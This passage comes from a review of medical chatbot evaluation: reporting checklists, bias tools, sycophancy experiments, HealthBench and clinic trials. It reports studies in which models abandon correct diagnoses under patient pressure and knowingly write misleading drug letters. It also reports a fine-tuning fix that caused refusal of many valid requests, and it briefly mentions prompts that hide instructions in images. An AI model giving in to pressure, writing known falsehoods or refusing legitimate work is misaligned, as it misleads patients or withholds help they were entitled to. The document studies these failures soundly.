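A team that tests a chatbot's health advice could now reasonably use any of the four checklists. Park and colleagues say that MI-CLEAR-LLM complements the broader ones by covering the choice and use of the model in more detail. It does so for temperature and test-data independence, which CHART barely mentions. Mese and colleagues likewise present REFINE as a complement to older guidelines, but its sections on prompts and randomness overlap heavily with MI-CLEAR-LLM. Five of the seven people who wrote the updated MI-CLEAR-LLM also contributed to REFINE, so they could perhaps have produced one checklist instead of two.

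For a study of health advice, CHART plus the MI-CLEAR-LLM items on randomness and test data would cover most of what readers need. Following all four guidelines would mean answering many questions several times.

Reviews are also harder to compare because they use different checklists. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* assessed papers with TRIPOD-LLM and an adapted tool for studies of diagnostic tests. *Clinical applications of large language models in knee osteoarthritis* used CLEAR-LLM. If one review finds better reporting than the other, the difference may come from the tools they used.

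Enforcement is a more serious problem. Huo and colleagues call on clinical journals to adopt CHART and expect the main barrier to be getting it to the right people. They have listed it with the EQUATOR Network, which maintains a library of reporting guidelines, and planned a website with fillable forms. Huo's co-authors include editors at JAMA, The BMJ, The Lancet and Annals of Internal Medicine, who are well placed to promote it.

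But authors who know about a checklist can still complete it badly. CHART asks them for the page number of each item, which shows where the information is but not whether it is adequate. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a completed form, marks the item on a study protocol "N/A". Any study can have a protocol, so readers can't tell whether the team didn't write one or didn't share it. For studies in clinical settings, TRIPOD-LLM avoids this ambiguity by asking authors to say where the protocol is or that they didn't prepare one.

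Journals might use LLMs to check papers against a guideline, but the result could depend on the model. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, three models scored the same 20 published trials. Average compliance was 81% when scored by ChatGPT-4o, 64% by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55% by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Editors would need to compare such scores with those of trained people before relying on them.

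Even complete reporting doesn't make a study valid. The invented study in CHART's companion article, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), is an example. In it, ChatGPT gives correct advice on 58 of 60 cases of appendicitis. Its write-up addresses all the methods items, partly by stating that the raters knew which chatbot they were judging and that the team did not assess reproducibility. It also names an exact GPT-4o snapshot and a temperature of 0.8, although the team used the public chat page, where users can't normally choose either.

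The example contradicts itself about harm. Under one item, surgeons say that one of the two wrong answers could have caused considerable harm by delaying an operation. Under the next item, the team reports detecting no potentially harmful answers. The article warns that its examples show how to use the checklist and are not models of good methodology. Still, an editor who only checked that every item had an entry would have missed the contradiction.

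Huo and colleagues accept that CHART is not a tool for judging quality. They hope that authors who have to report on blinding or a reference standard will think about these earlier and design better studies. This is plausible, especially if a team reads the checklist before collecting data, but nobody has tested it. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a study of advice on mouth ulcers, sensibly used CHART to make its report more transparent and did not treat the completed checklist as validation of its methods.

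### A tool for judging bias

Reviewers use a risk-of-bias tool to judge whether a study's methods could have pushed its results in one direction. A paper that states its raters were not blinded satisfies the CHART item on blinding, but reviewers using a risk-of-bias tool would count the lack of blinding against it. They still depend on good reporting, because they can't judge a method that the paper doesn't describe.

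When Huo and colleagues reviewed the 137 studies, no validated tool of this kind existed for chatbot studies. Reviewers borrowed tools from other fields, but these fit badly because most were designed for studies of patients. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* found that in five of six chatbot studies, the "population" was a set of questions or cases.

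A dedicated tool appeared in April 2026. Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, describe it as the first for studies in which people judge an LLM's answers to free-text questions. A reviewer rates the risk of bias as low, high or unclear in nine areas, grouped into five domains:

| Domain | What the reviewer considers |
|---|---|
| Questions | Where they came from, how the team selected them, and whether it changed them |
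| Reference answers | Whether they represent a true standard, and how the team selected them |
| LLM answers | How many the team generated, and which ones it assessed |
| Evaluators | Whether they suit the quality they rate, and whether they knew who wrote the answers |
| Outcomes | Whether the measures fit the study's aim, and whether the team chose them in advance |

Ye and colleagues developed the tool through a Delphi process with 19 people, most of them from Alberta. Four physicians then tried it on 16 randomly selected studies, with two rating each study independently and without training. They agreed on 86.1% of the ratings, with a kappa of 0.70. Agreement was best on how researchers had selected their questions (kappa 0.86) and poor on how they had selected the LLM's answers (0.30). The overall kappa was 0.63 before peer review led Ye and colleagues to remove the domains on reporting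 and conflicts of interest.

These figures are promising given that the raters were untrained, but 16 studies is a small sample, and nobody outside the project has validated the tool. Agreement between raters also doesn't show that their ratings are right. To test that, researchers could check whether studies rated as having a high risk of bias report systematically better chatbot scores than low-risk studies of the same models on similar questions.

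Applying the tool to the visual field study would identify issues that CHART doesn't cover. Experts wrote the questions from the patient's perspective, so real patients might phrase them differently. Ophthalmology researchers judged whether lay people could understand the answers, but Ye and colleagues would prefer patients to judge this and physicians to judge accuracy. The blinding and the written reference answers would count in the study's favour.

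The tool has no domain for sample size, because a small sample makes a result imprecise without necessarily biasing it. A study with ten well-chosen questions could get a low-risk rating in every domain and still be too small to distinguish a good chatbot from a mediocre one, so reviewers also need to look at the confidence intervals.

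## What the studies can and cannot tell alignment researchers

A careful, well-reported study can still be the wrong evidence for a particular claim. Alignment researchers might want to draw at least six kinds of conclusion about a model's failures, and each needs different evidence. The table compares that evidence with what a typical study provides when it asks a few dozen questions once each.

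| Claim | Evidence needed | Does a typical study supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | The exact prompt and answer, and an expert's explanation of the error | Often, if the team publishes the answers |
| How often it occurs | A large random sample of what users really ask | No |
| One model is safer than another | The same questions for both models, enough of them to separate the two, and a separate count of harmful answers | Only when the gap is large |
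| Models are improving | The same test and scoring for old and new models | Rarely |
| Why the failure happens | Experiments that change one factor at a time, or access to the model's internal activity | No |
| What the model tends to do when users push or mislead it | Proof that the model knows the answer, then pressure, then a comparison with a conversation without pressure | No |

### What each claim needs

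One documented case can establish that a failure exists. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes an elderly man with leukaemia whose chatbot convinced him in 2025 that he had a rare complication. He refused the treatment his oncologist recommended and relented only when it was too late. The case shows that a chatbot can reinforce a patient's false belief, although he might have refused the treatment anyway.

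Estimating how often a failure occurs takes many questions, and the choice of questions can matter more than the choice of model. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 medical questions for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. When a simulated user challenged a correct answer, the odds of sycophancy were about 16 times as high for a question one standard deviation more prone to it than average, and 5.6 times as high for a model one standard deviation more prone to it than average. Models gave in on 16.6% of questions about epidemiology and risk factors, but on only 1.8% to 5.5% of questions in the other four categories. Two teams with 30 questions each could therefore report very different rates for the same model.

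Whether one model is safer than another can depend on which failure researchers count. Manoranjan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna almost never accepted a patient's claim to have an invented disease (2.8% of conversations). But when patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis that resembled the right one, Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, slightly more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B (39.9%). Luna usually switched to a diagnosis the patient had not suggested, so researchers who counted only agreement with the patient would have missed most of these changes.

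Comparing scores across the almost four years of this literature is not a reliable way to measure improvement. If a chatbot scored 70% in a 2023 paper and its successor scored 90% in 2026, the questions, raters and scales have probably changed too. A fair comparison would run both models on the same test while both are available. Better accuracy also doesn't guarantee better behaviour. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 19 models responded to patients who demanded unnecessary treatment. Newer models, larger models and those with higher scores on medical benchmarks were not consistently better at refusing.

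Clinicians can rarely find out why a model failed, because they see only the prompt and the answer. In 136 of the 137 studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed, the model was closed, so outsiders could not inspect its weights or training. When a paper blames a wrong answer on poor training data or a misunderstood question, that explanation is usually a hypothesis. It may be a good one, since clinicians know which medical facts are easy to confuse, but testing it requires another experiment.

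### Capability and tendency

A capability is something a model can do, such as naming the right drug, while a tendency is what it usually does when it could act in more than one way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls tendencies "propensities" and argues that researchers have measured them far less carefully than capabilities. A model with excellent communication skills may still be bad at persuading people if it has little tendency to manipulate.

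Four chatbot tendencies matter especially in medical advice: flattering users by agreeing with them, inventing facts or references, overstating certainty, and withholding information. Doctors can have the same faults, and an exam would not reveal them in chatbots or doctors.

An accuracy score mixes capability with tendency. Ignoring lucky guesses,

accuracy = k × s

where k is the share of questions to which the model knows the answer, and s is how often it gives that answer when it knows it. Suppose one chatbot knows 80% of the answers and always gives them. Another knows 95% but abandons some of them to please the user, so that s is 0.84. Both score 80%. The first needs more medical knowledge, while the second needs to stop giving in, and more medical training might not help it do so.

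The score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of wrong answer. If two chatbots each miss 20 questions out of 100, one may have answered "I don't know" 20 times and the other may have given 20 confident, made-up answers. Patients would be much safer with the first. Clinicians who grade the answers will often notice the difference, but they don't record it when they mark both kinds of answer "incorrect".

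Some tendencies, such as sycophancy, can't appear in a typical study. A neutral question like "Does my baby need vitamin D?" gives the chatbot no opinion to agree with. A chatbot could answer all 44 of the Suzhou team's questions correctly and still retract half of those answers if a parent objected.

Few medical studies measure anything other than the quality of the answer. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* sorted 247 studies by what they measured. Accuracy was the largest category, with 143 studies (58%). Harmful information had 23 (9%), robustness (whether a model still performs well when the input changes) had 17 (7%), and security had none. The robustness count may be too high, because the review included ratings of coherence and redundancy in it. Its second-largest category, fairness and inclusiveness, included ratings of how concise an answer was.

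Measuring a tendency also requires a different scale from measuring a capability. More of a capability is better, but a chatbot can be too cautious as well as too confident. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore marks a range on a scale from −3 to +3 for each test item and compares the model's responses with that range. Researchers have already used this method to measure ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. It would be useful to measure this in medical chatbots too.

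### Requests built on a false premise

The clearest medical test of a model's tendencies uses drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 50 such drugs, from very common to rarer ones. An earlier study by members of the team had shown that the models could match the two names almost perfectly. The team then asked five models to write a persuasive letter warning people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and telling them to take the generic instead. Both names refer to the same drug, so a model that complies is writing something it knows enough to recognise as false.

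All three GPT models wrote the letter every time. The researchers then tried two additions to the prompt: a statement that the model could refuse, and an instruction to first recall how the two names were related.

| Model | Refusals out of 50, original request | Refusals out of 50, both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | At least 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | At least 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | 46 |
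| Llama 3 8B | 3 | At least 33 |

With only permission to refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 times and GPT-4o 31 times. With both additions, each refused and correctly explained the problem 47 times. But Llama 3 8B, the smallest Llama model, refused 33 times without giving the correct reason, which suggests that it had become more likely to refuse without detecting what was wrong.

A few extra sentences with no new medical facts removed most of the original failures in the larger models, which is strong evidence that those failures did not come from ignorance. The evidence about what did cause them is weaker. Chen, Gao and colleagues plausibly blame training that rewards helpfulness, but they did not compare models from before and after such training.

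The 100% figure is also limited because all 50 requests, sent at temperature zero, were for the same letter with different drug names. They are closer to one question asked 50 times than to 50 different questions. The result shows that these models reliably complied with this request, but not that they would comply with every illogical request.

The team also tried to change the tendency itself by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of good refusals. They then tested the models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples. Refusals rose from 12 to 100 for GPT-4o-mini and from 30 to 99 for Llama 3 8B. The improvement carried over to requests about singers, writers and places with two names, and scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed. These results are encouraging, especially since training the Llama model took less than an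 hour, but all the refusal tests used the same trick of treating one thing as two.

The fix also led the models to refuse some reasonable requests, a problem that did not show up in the benchmark results. Given 20 such requests, including some for letters about real drug recalls, the retrained GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and the retrained Llama 3 8B with only 12. Chen, Gao and colleagues write that the training did not lead to over-rejection, because the models explained their refusals and still mostly complied. But refusing a quarter or more of valid requests seems a serious fault in a tool that a hospital might use to warn patients, although 20 requests are too few to measure the refusal rate precisely.

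### What happens when users push back

In the drug study, each model received one message. Peng and colleagues tested what happens when a patient, played by an LLM, keeps arguing for a CT scan for a simple headache, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or opioids for recent back pain. The model under test played the doctor and had the relevant guideline in its instructions, so it couldn't fail through ignorance of the rule. After ten exchanges, three other LLMs voted on whether it had given in.

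Two of the 19 models never gave in and one always did. Seven gave in less than 10% of the time, and six more than half the time. Patients got the CT scan in 44% of conversations but the opioids in only 27%, perhaps because the harm from opioids is more obvious. The kind of argument hardly mattered, since fear, anecdotes, persistence, confident assertion and claims about scientific studies all succeeded between 35% and 39% of the time. Two physicians checked 95 conversations and agreed almost perfectly with the LLM judges. But each model's 75 conversations came from only three medical scenarios, so a perfect record is good evidence about those three requests but limited evidence about others.

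Manoranjan and colleagues varied how wrong a simulated patient's suggested diagnosis was. They rewrote 1,391 cases from exams and case reports as first-person accounts, and each of nine models listed its five most likely diagnoses. The patient then insisted for three turns on the correct diagnosis, a similar but wrong one, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or a disease the researchers had made up. The patient never added a symptom, so the models had no new information about the case to justify changing their diagnoses.

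On average, the models made the patient's false belief their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The rate rose to 32.1% when the belief resembled the correct diagnosis. Gemma-3-27B accepted invented diseases half the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The models adopted the false belief most often, in 43.0% of conversations, when patients claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had long dismissed.

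The experiment also included patients who disagreed without suggesting a diagnosis. These patients changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations, more often than three of the four types of patient who argued for a particular disease. Much of what looks like agreement with the patient may therefore be a tendency to abandon an answer after any objection. Without this control group, researchers could not have distinguished between these two explanations.

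Many of the cases were hard, and a model that starts with the wrong diagnosis should reconsider when someone objects. The loss of accuracy is a better measure of the damage than how often models changed their diagnoses. On the exam cases, every model's accuracy fell when patients insisted on a similar but wrong diagnosis, by between 11 and 32 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 points. Manoranjan and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the same models might do better, or possibly worse, with it on.

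Ping and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 1.2 million trials. They varied who the user claimed to be, what evidence the user offered, when the false claim appeared, and whether the model had the correct answer in its instructions. When the false claim challenged an earlier answer, they kept only trials in which that answer had been correct. Models accepted the claim in 7.0% of those trials, compared with 2.5% when it was part of the first question. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a model that endorses a false claim in the first question may lack the correct information. But even with the correct answer in their instructions, models abandoned a correct reply in 6.3% of trials.

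Some of the results were hard to predict. Fake evidence made models more likely to accept a claim made in the first question but less likely to accept one made as a later challenge, which seemed to get closer scrutiny. Models accepted claims more often from users who said they were physicians than from laypeople (9.0% against 5.1% for later challenges). SycEval, an earlier study, found more sycophancy when the claim came first, but Ping and colleagues found the opposite, so the effect of timing is not settled.

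Ping and colleagues also looked for causes in the written reasoning of two models. A model gave in about 77% of the time when more than 40% of the sentences re-examined its earlier answer, and less than 2% of the time when few did. Doubting an answer might lead a model to drop it, or a model that is already going to drop its answer might write more doubts. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

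| Experiment | What the user does | What counts as giving in | How often models gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Gao and colleagues | Requests a letter that treats one drug as two | Writing the letter | 58% to 100%, depending on the model |
| Peng and colleagues | Demands unnecessary care over ten exchanges | Agreeing to provide it | 0% to 100%, depending on the model |
| Manoranjan and colleagues | Insists on a false diagnosis for three turns | Making it the leading diagnosis | 23.2% on average |
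| Ping and colleagues | Makes a false medical claim, sometimes with fake evidence | Endorsing the claim | 4.7% on average |

All four teams describe what they measured as sycophancy, but their averages and ranges differ widely. The studies tested different models, and they also used different requests, amounts of pressure and definitions of giving in. A statement such as "medical chatbots are sycophantic 23% of the time" therefore means little without a description of the test. Comparisons between models within one experiment are more trustworthy because every model faced the same users.

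### Whether the tests resemble medical practice

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) examined how realistic such tests are in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*. They found 33 robustness studies published by September 2025. In 16 of them (49%), researchers used misleading prompts, which contain confusing, incomplete or contradictory information. In 13 (39%), they used adversarial prompts, which exploit a model's weaknesses, for instance by hiding instructions in a medical image. Some studies used both.

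Only 11 of the 33 studies clearly mimicked situations that could plausibly arise in medical practice. Three were mixed, and 19 did not, 15 of them because the prompt was designed to deceive the model. Plausible tests were more common when the team included experts in the relevant field (8 of 19 studies) than when it did not (3 of 14), though these numbers are small.

The classification is debatable in places. Chang and colleagues define misleading prompts as ones set in a clinically plausible scenario, but in their table they rate five of the 16 studies that used such prompts as implausible. One of the five is an earlier version of the drug-name study by Chen, Gao and colleagues. A patient who doesn't know that Tylenol is acetaminophen could easily ask why one is safer than the other, but they tested a request for a persuasive letter about new side effects, which few patients would make.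 Chang and colleagues also judged plausibility by what a practising clinician might say, and patients say many things that clinicians would not.

An unrealistic test can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't show how often the failure will occur in a clinic. Alignment researchers still have good reason to use adversarial prompts, because they often search for the worst a model can do, and someone who wants to misuse a chatbot won't limit themselves to plausible questions. Chang and colleagues recommend using both realistic and adversarial tests, since they serve different purposes. They also point out that nearly all the studies tested isolated prompts, whereas diagnosis in practice develops as new information arrives.

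Researchers can make even an unrealistic test more informative by first checking what the model knows. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes an audit that gave 16 models ordinary exam questions, then altered only those a model had answered correctly. A wrong answer to the altered version is therefore less likely to be due to missing knowledge.

### Two separate literatures

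Papers on medical LLMs seldom cover both what the models can do and how to keep them safe. Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of their records for 18 themes and found that the themes formed two groups of nine, based on which ones appeared together. The technical group includes prompting, reasoning, retrieval (letting a model look up documents) and benchmark validity. The governance group includes hallucination, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), guardrails, human oversight, privacy and regulation.

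The strongest link, between hallucination and retrieval, connected the two groups. These topics appeared together almost four times as often as they would have by chance, because retrieval is the usual technical remedy for invented facts. All the other links of similar strength were within the technical group. Someone who reads only papers on prompting could therefore easily miss the work on calibration, even though changing a prompt can alter how confident a model sounds.

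Bin Tareaf and colleagues go further and write that the two literatures overlap little in authorship. Their analysis doesn't show this, because it compared themes, not authors. The same person could write one paper on prompting and another on privacy. A team may also measure safety without mentioning it in the abstract. PubMed records are also weak evidence about alignment research, because much of it appears in computer science venues and on preprint servers.

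Only about 0.7% of the studies of benchmark validity in the collection were "trial-grade", and the figure was about the same for studies of guardrails, compared with 2.5% of all the records. The term "trial-grade" includes observational studies, which made up 208 of the 296 trial-grade records in the whole collection. Another 84 were randomised trials and four were other clinical trials.

Testing a benchmark's validity usually doesn't require a clinical trial. To find out whether an exam score predicts how a model handles patients, researchers can compare its exam answers with its answers on hospital records, as Alaa and colleagues did, without randomly assigning anyone to a group. PubMed's indexers would have little reason to label such a comparison a clinical trial or an observational study, so the share of papers with those labels could stay close to zero even if the work on benchmark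 validity were good. A more useful figure would be the share of benchmarks that anyone has checked against patient data.

Trials make more sense for guardrails, but only for studying how they affect people's behavior. Laboratory tests can show whether a filter blocks dangerous advice, and they can cover far more attempts than a trial could. They can't show whether people act more safely as a result, because users might ignore a warning or rephrase the question until the chatbot answers. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot with or without the guardrail, much as Bean and colleagues assigned people to different models. The scarcity of trials therefore matters much more for learning how guardrails affect users than for learning what they block.

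### What clinicians' studies offer

Some researchers already connect alignment with medicine. Joy and Farhan (2026) call sycophancy "a broader alignment failure" in *MedPRESS*, a test of how models respond to pressure from patients. Manoranjan and colleagues, several of whom study sycophancy in general, build on the drug-name study. Like Ping and colleagues, they took their material from existing sets of questions with established answers. They explain that collections of everyday medical dialogue don't come with verified diagnoses. Answers that clinicians have graded in published studies could help fill this gap if the papers include more than the scores.

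The most valuable part of a study is often its description of what was wrong with the chatbots' answers, because a score such as 3 out of 5 doesn't show researchers what to test. The Suzhou raters objected that chatbots treated laboratory thresholds for vitamin D too rigidly. A reader without medical training would probably have missed this, because a precise threshold sounds more expert than a vague one. Researchers could test for this rigidity by asking about children just above and just below a threshold and checking whether the advice changes abruptly when a pediatrician's would not.

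Independence from the developers is another strength. OpenAI had 262 physicians contribute to its HealthBench test, far more expert help than any hospital team could afford. But OpenAI also sells the models it tests and decides which results to publish. The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health had serious flaws, but other researchers could examine those flaws and run their own versions of the test, which they could not have done with an unpublished internal test.

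Records of disagreement between experts are also useful, but many teams treat disagreement as noise and report only the average or majority view. When physicians disagree about whether an asthma patient needs the emergency room, a chatbot that changes its advice after an objection may be reasonable rather than sycophantic. Researchers who know which cases are disputed can leave them out of a sycophancy test, or use them to test whether a model expresses uncertainty. Experts also need to review the answers that researchers intend to be wrong. An emergency physician examined 350 of the cases that Manoranjan and colleagues used and found that seven of the supposedly unrelated diseases were closer to the correct diagnosis than intended.

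Shared transcripts let other people look for failures that the original team wasn't studying. Chen, Gao and colleagues released all their prompts and all the models' answers, so anyone can check how an LLM judge classified the answers or count something else, such as how many letters contain a specific, invented side effect. When clinicians publish their transcripts, alignment researchers can search them for invented references, unjustified certainty and missing warnings. But researchers can't study how a chatbot responds to pressure if every conversation ended after the first answer, as in the Suzhou study.

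## Study designs that would tell more

Readers could learn more from most expert evaluation studies without the raters spending more time. The simplest change is to spread the same number of ratings over more questions.

### The same ratings spread over more questions

Suppose a team asks a chatbot 30 questions and five raters score every answer, which makes 150 ratings. With the same number of ratings, the team could cover 120 questions. One rater would score each answer, and for 15 of the answers, two more raters would also give scores so that the team could measure agreement. That makes 120 + 30 = 150 ratings, still 30 per rater.

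If the chatbot's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error from the choice of questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 7.3 percentage points with 30 questions and √(0.8 × 0.2 / 120) = 3.7 points with 120. If no answer is harmful, the highest plausible harm rate is 10% with 30 questions and 2.5% with 120.

The figure of 7.3 holds only if the raters always agree. If they often disagree, averaging five ratings removes some of the noise, and the redesign gains less.

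| Correlation between two raters' scores | Standard error, 30 questions with five ratings each | Standard error, 120 questions with one rating each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 7.3 points | 3.7 points |
| 0.84 | 6.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 0.25 | 4.6 points | 3.7 points |

The calculation also assumes that the extra questions are as representative as the first 30, that the team assigns questions to raters at random, and that new questions take no time to prepare. The last assumption is the least realistic. If choosing a question and writing its reference answer takes as long as three ratings, the original study takes as long as 240 ratings. In the same time, the team could cover about 52 questions, with 15 of them still scored three times, and the standard error would be 5.5 points.

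The main drawback is that a single rating is less reliable than a panel's verdict. Suppose the chatbot's true accuracy is 80% and each rater misjudges one answer in ten, whether the answer is right or wrong. The measured accuracy would be 79.5% with a majority vote of five raters but 74% with single ratings, and adding questions would not remove this error. Agreement on the 15 shared answers can indicate the problem only roughly. If all three raters agree on 13 of the 15, the 95% interval for their rate of full agreement runs from 62% to 96%.

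A single rater also misses more of the dangerous answers than five raters would. Suppose 5% of answers contain a dangerous mistake and each rater notices 70% of such mistakes. Five raters would catch nearly all of the 1.5 expected among 30 answers, while the redesign would catch about 4.4 of the six expected among 120. The redesign therefore finds more dangerous answers but underestimates how common they are. In comparisons of chatbots, the same rater should also score every chatbot's answer to a question, so that a strict rater lowers all the scores equally.

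Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, used a design of this kind to study clinics in Kenya. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 patient visits, with two physicians for 1,387 of them and one for the other 4,279. The double ratings exposed a serious weakness that single ratings would have hidden. The physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, even after training with examples for every point on the scale.

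### Criteria that clinicians can reuse

When clinicians score a model's answers, those scores become less useful once its developer replaces the model. Clinicians can instead write down what a good answer must contain and apply those criteria to the answers of every later model.

OpenAI's HealthBench does this on a large scale. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese alternative, HealthBench's physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion adds or subtracts points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). In an invented example about a newborn with a fever, an answer earns 10 points for recommending emergency care and 5 for asking about feeding, and loses 8 for suggesting aspirin. An answer that recommends both emergency care and aspirin would get 2 of 15 points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades each answer against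 the criteria, and OpenAI checked its grading against that of physicians.

A HealthBench score doesn't measure how often patients get bad advice. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the test conversations were either synthetic or came from people trying to provoke failures, and that OpenAI selected them for difficulty. HealthBench's point system also lets a good recommendation offset a dangerous one. *ClinConsensus* reduces this problem by giving no credit to an answer that meets too few of its 30 criteria. PhysicianBench, a test on simulated patient records, counts a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint.

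Other criticisms come from researchers with competing tests. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians weighted the criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the criteria favour exhaustive, cautious answers. It also describes the conversations as single-turn, while OpenAI calls them multi-turn. A conversation can contain several earlier messages, but the model writes only the next reply, so HealthBench can't show whether the model would stick to its answer if the user kept objecting.

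HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, only about a tenth as many as the original. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes it in a larger set of tests, reports a score that adjusts for the length of the answer. This adjustment addresses part of the complaint about exhaustive answers.

MedHELM covers a wider range of work. A team mostly at Stanford and Microsoft listed 121 medical tasks with the help of 29 clinicians and grouped them into 22 subcategories, from diagnosis to billing. They assembled 35 benchmarks, at least one for each subcategory. Of the 13 they created from scratch, 12 use electronic health records. The nine models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on communicating with patients but only 0.53 to 0.63 on administrative work, a difference that a study of patient questions could not have shown.

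MedHELM covers 22 subcategories, but 15 of them have only one benchmark. Its overall ranking depends on how one combines the results. DeepSeek R1 won the most head-to-head comparisons (66%), while o3-mini had the highest average score (0.77, against 0.75 for DeepSeek R1). A hospital that wants help with discharge notes should look at the benchmark for that task and ignore both rankings.

MedHELM uses three LLMs to grade free-text answers, but the evidence that they can stand in for clinicians is weak. Bedi, Cui and colleagues report good agreement with clinicians because the LLMs' intraclass correlation of 0.47 was slightly above the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.43). Both values are low, the comparison used only 56 cases, and the interval for the LLMs runs from 0.10 to 0.69. A simple measure of text similarity did almost as well, at 0.44.

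### Counting harmful recommendations

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test of the harm that could follow if a doctor acted on a model's advice. They chose 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from 4,356 written consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist about a patient. They altered details to protect the patients' privacy.

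Eight LLMs suggested good and bad actions for each case, and the team condensed these into 4,249 options, such as ordering a particular test. Three physicians rated every option from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A score of 3 or less means recommending the action is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Collecting several ratings per option is worth the effort here because the same ratings can be used to score every model tested.

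The main analysis covered 20 general or medical LLMs and four commercial tools that search medical sources before answering. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have produced such an error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Some of these omissions may be harmless. The LLM that grades the answers often marks an action as missing when the answer implies it without stating it, and a doctor might take an obvious step without advice. But the grader can penalise only listed actions, so a dangerous recommendation that isn't on the list would probably not lower the score. Wu and colleagues say that their figures are not estimates of how often patients come to harm.

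The test's 1,100 tasks are also equivalent to only about 120 to 180 independent cases, because each of the 100 cases has ten variants and a model's scores on versions of the same case are strongly correlated. If a system makes severe errors in 3 of 100 cases, the 95% interval for its severe error rate is 1% to 8%. The test can therefore distinguish the best systems from the worst, but not from each other. Wu and colleagues found no significant differences in severe errors among the four commercial tools.

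They also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six of the cases. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 or to any tool they liked did better than those restricted to conventional resources. But they often left out good suggestions from the model, and they scored below leading models alone. A test of the model alone would have overestimated the quality of the plans that physicians write with its help.

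### Testing a model in working clinics

None of these tests can show whether patients do better. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has studied this with AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit. It uses GPT-4o and shows green for no problem, yellow for advice and red for a serious concern. Most users are clinical officers, who have three years of training and treat patients without a doctor present.

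In the 2025 study by Korom and colleagues, Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. The analysis covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool judged that its users made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients were about equally likely to say they weren't feeling better (3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without).

A second, independently funded trial made the patients' health its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. They telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without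 it (2.0%).

After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the result favoured the tool instead, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the tool may have helped somewhat or not at all. The reversal may be due to the uneven spread of the groups across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

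Expert reviewers found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who used the tool. But the tool prompts clinicians to write more, and a reviewer who sees only the notes can't easily tell better care from better documentation. By the end of the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool were writing about a fifth more. Agweyu and colleagues also found no clear improvement in several decisions they checked separately, such as the correct use of antibiotics.

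The trial also shows how often the advice was unsafe in normal use, which a set of test questions can't show. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases.

### Pairs of cases that differ in one feature

A clinical trial can show that a tool helps, but it seldom shows why a model gives bad advice. Researchers can investigate that at much lower cost by testing the model on pairs of cases that differ in one feature.

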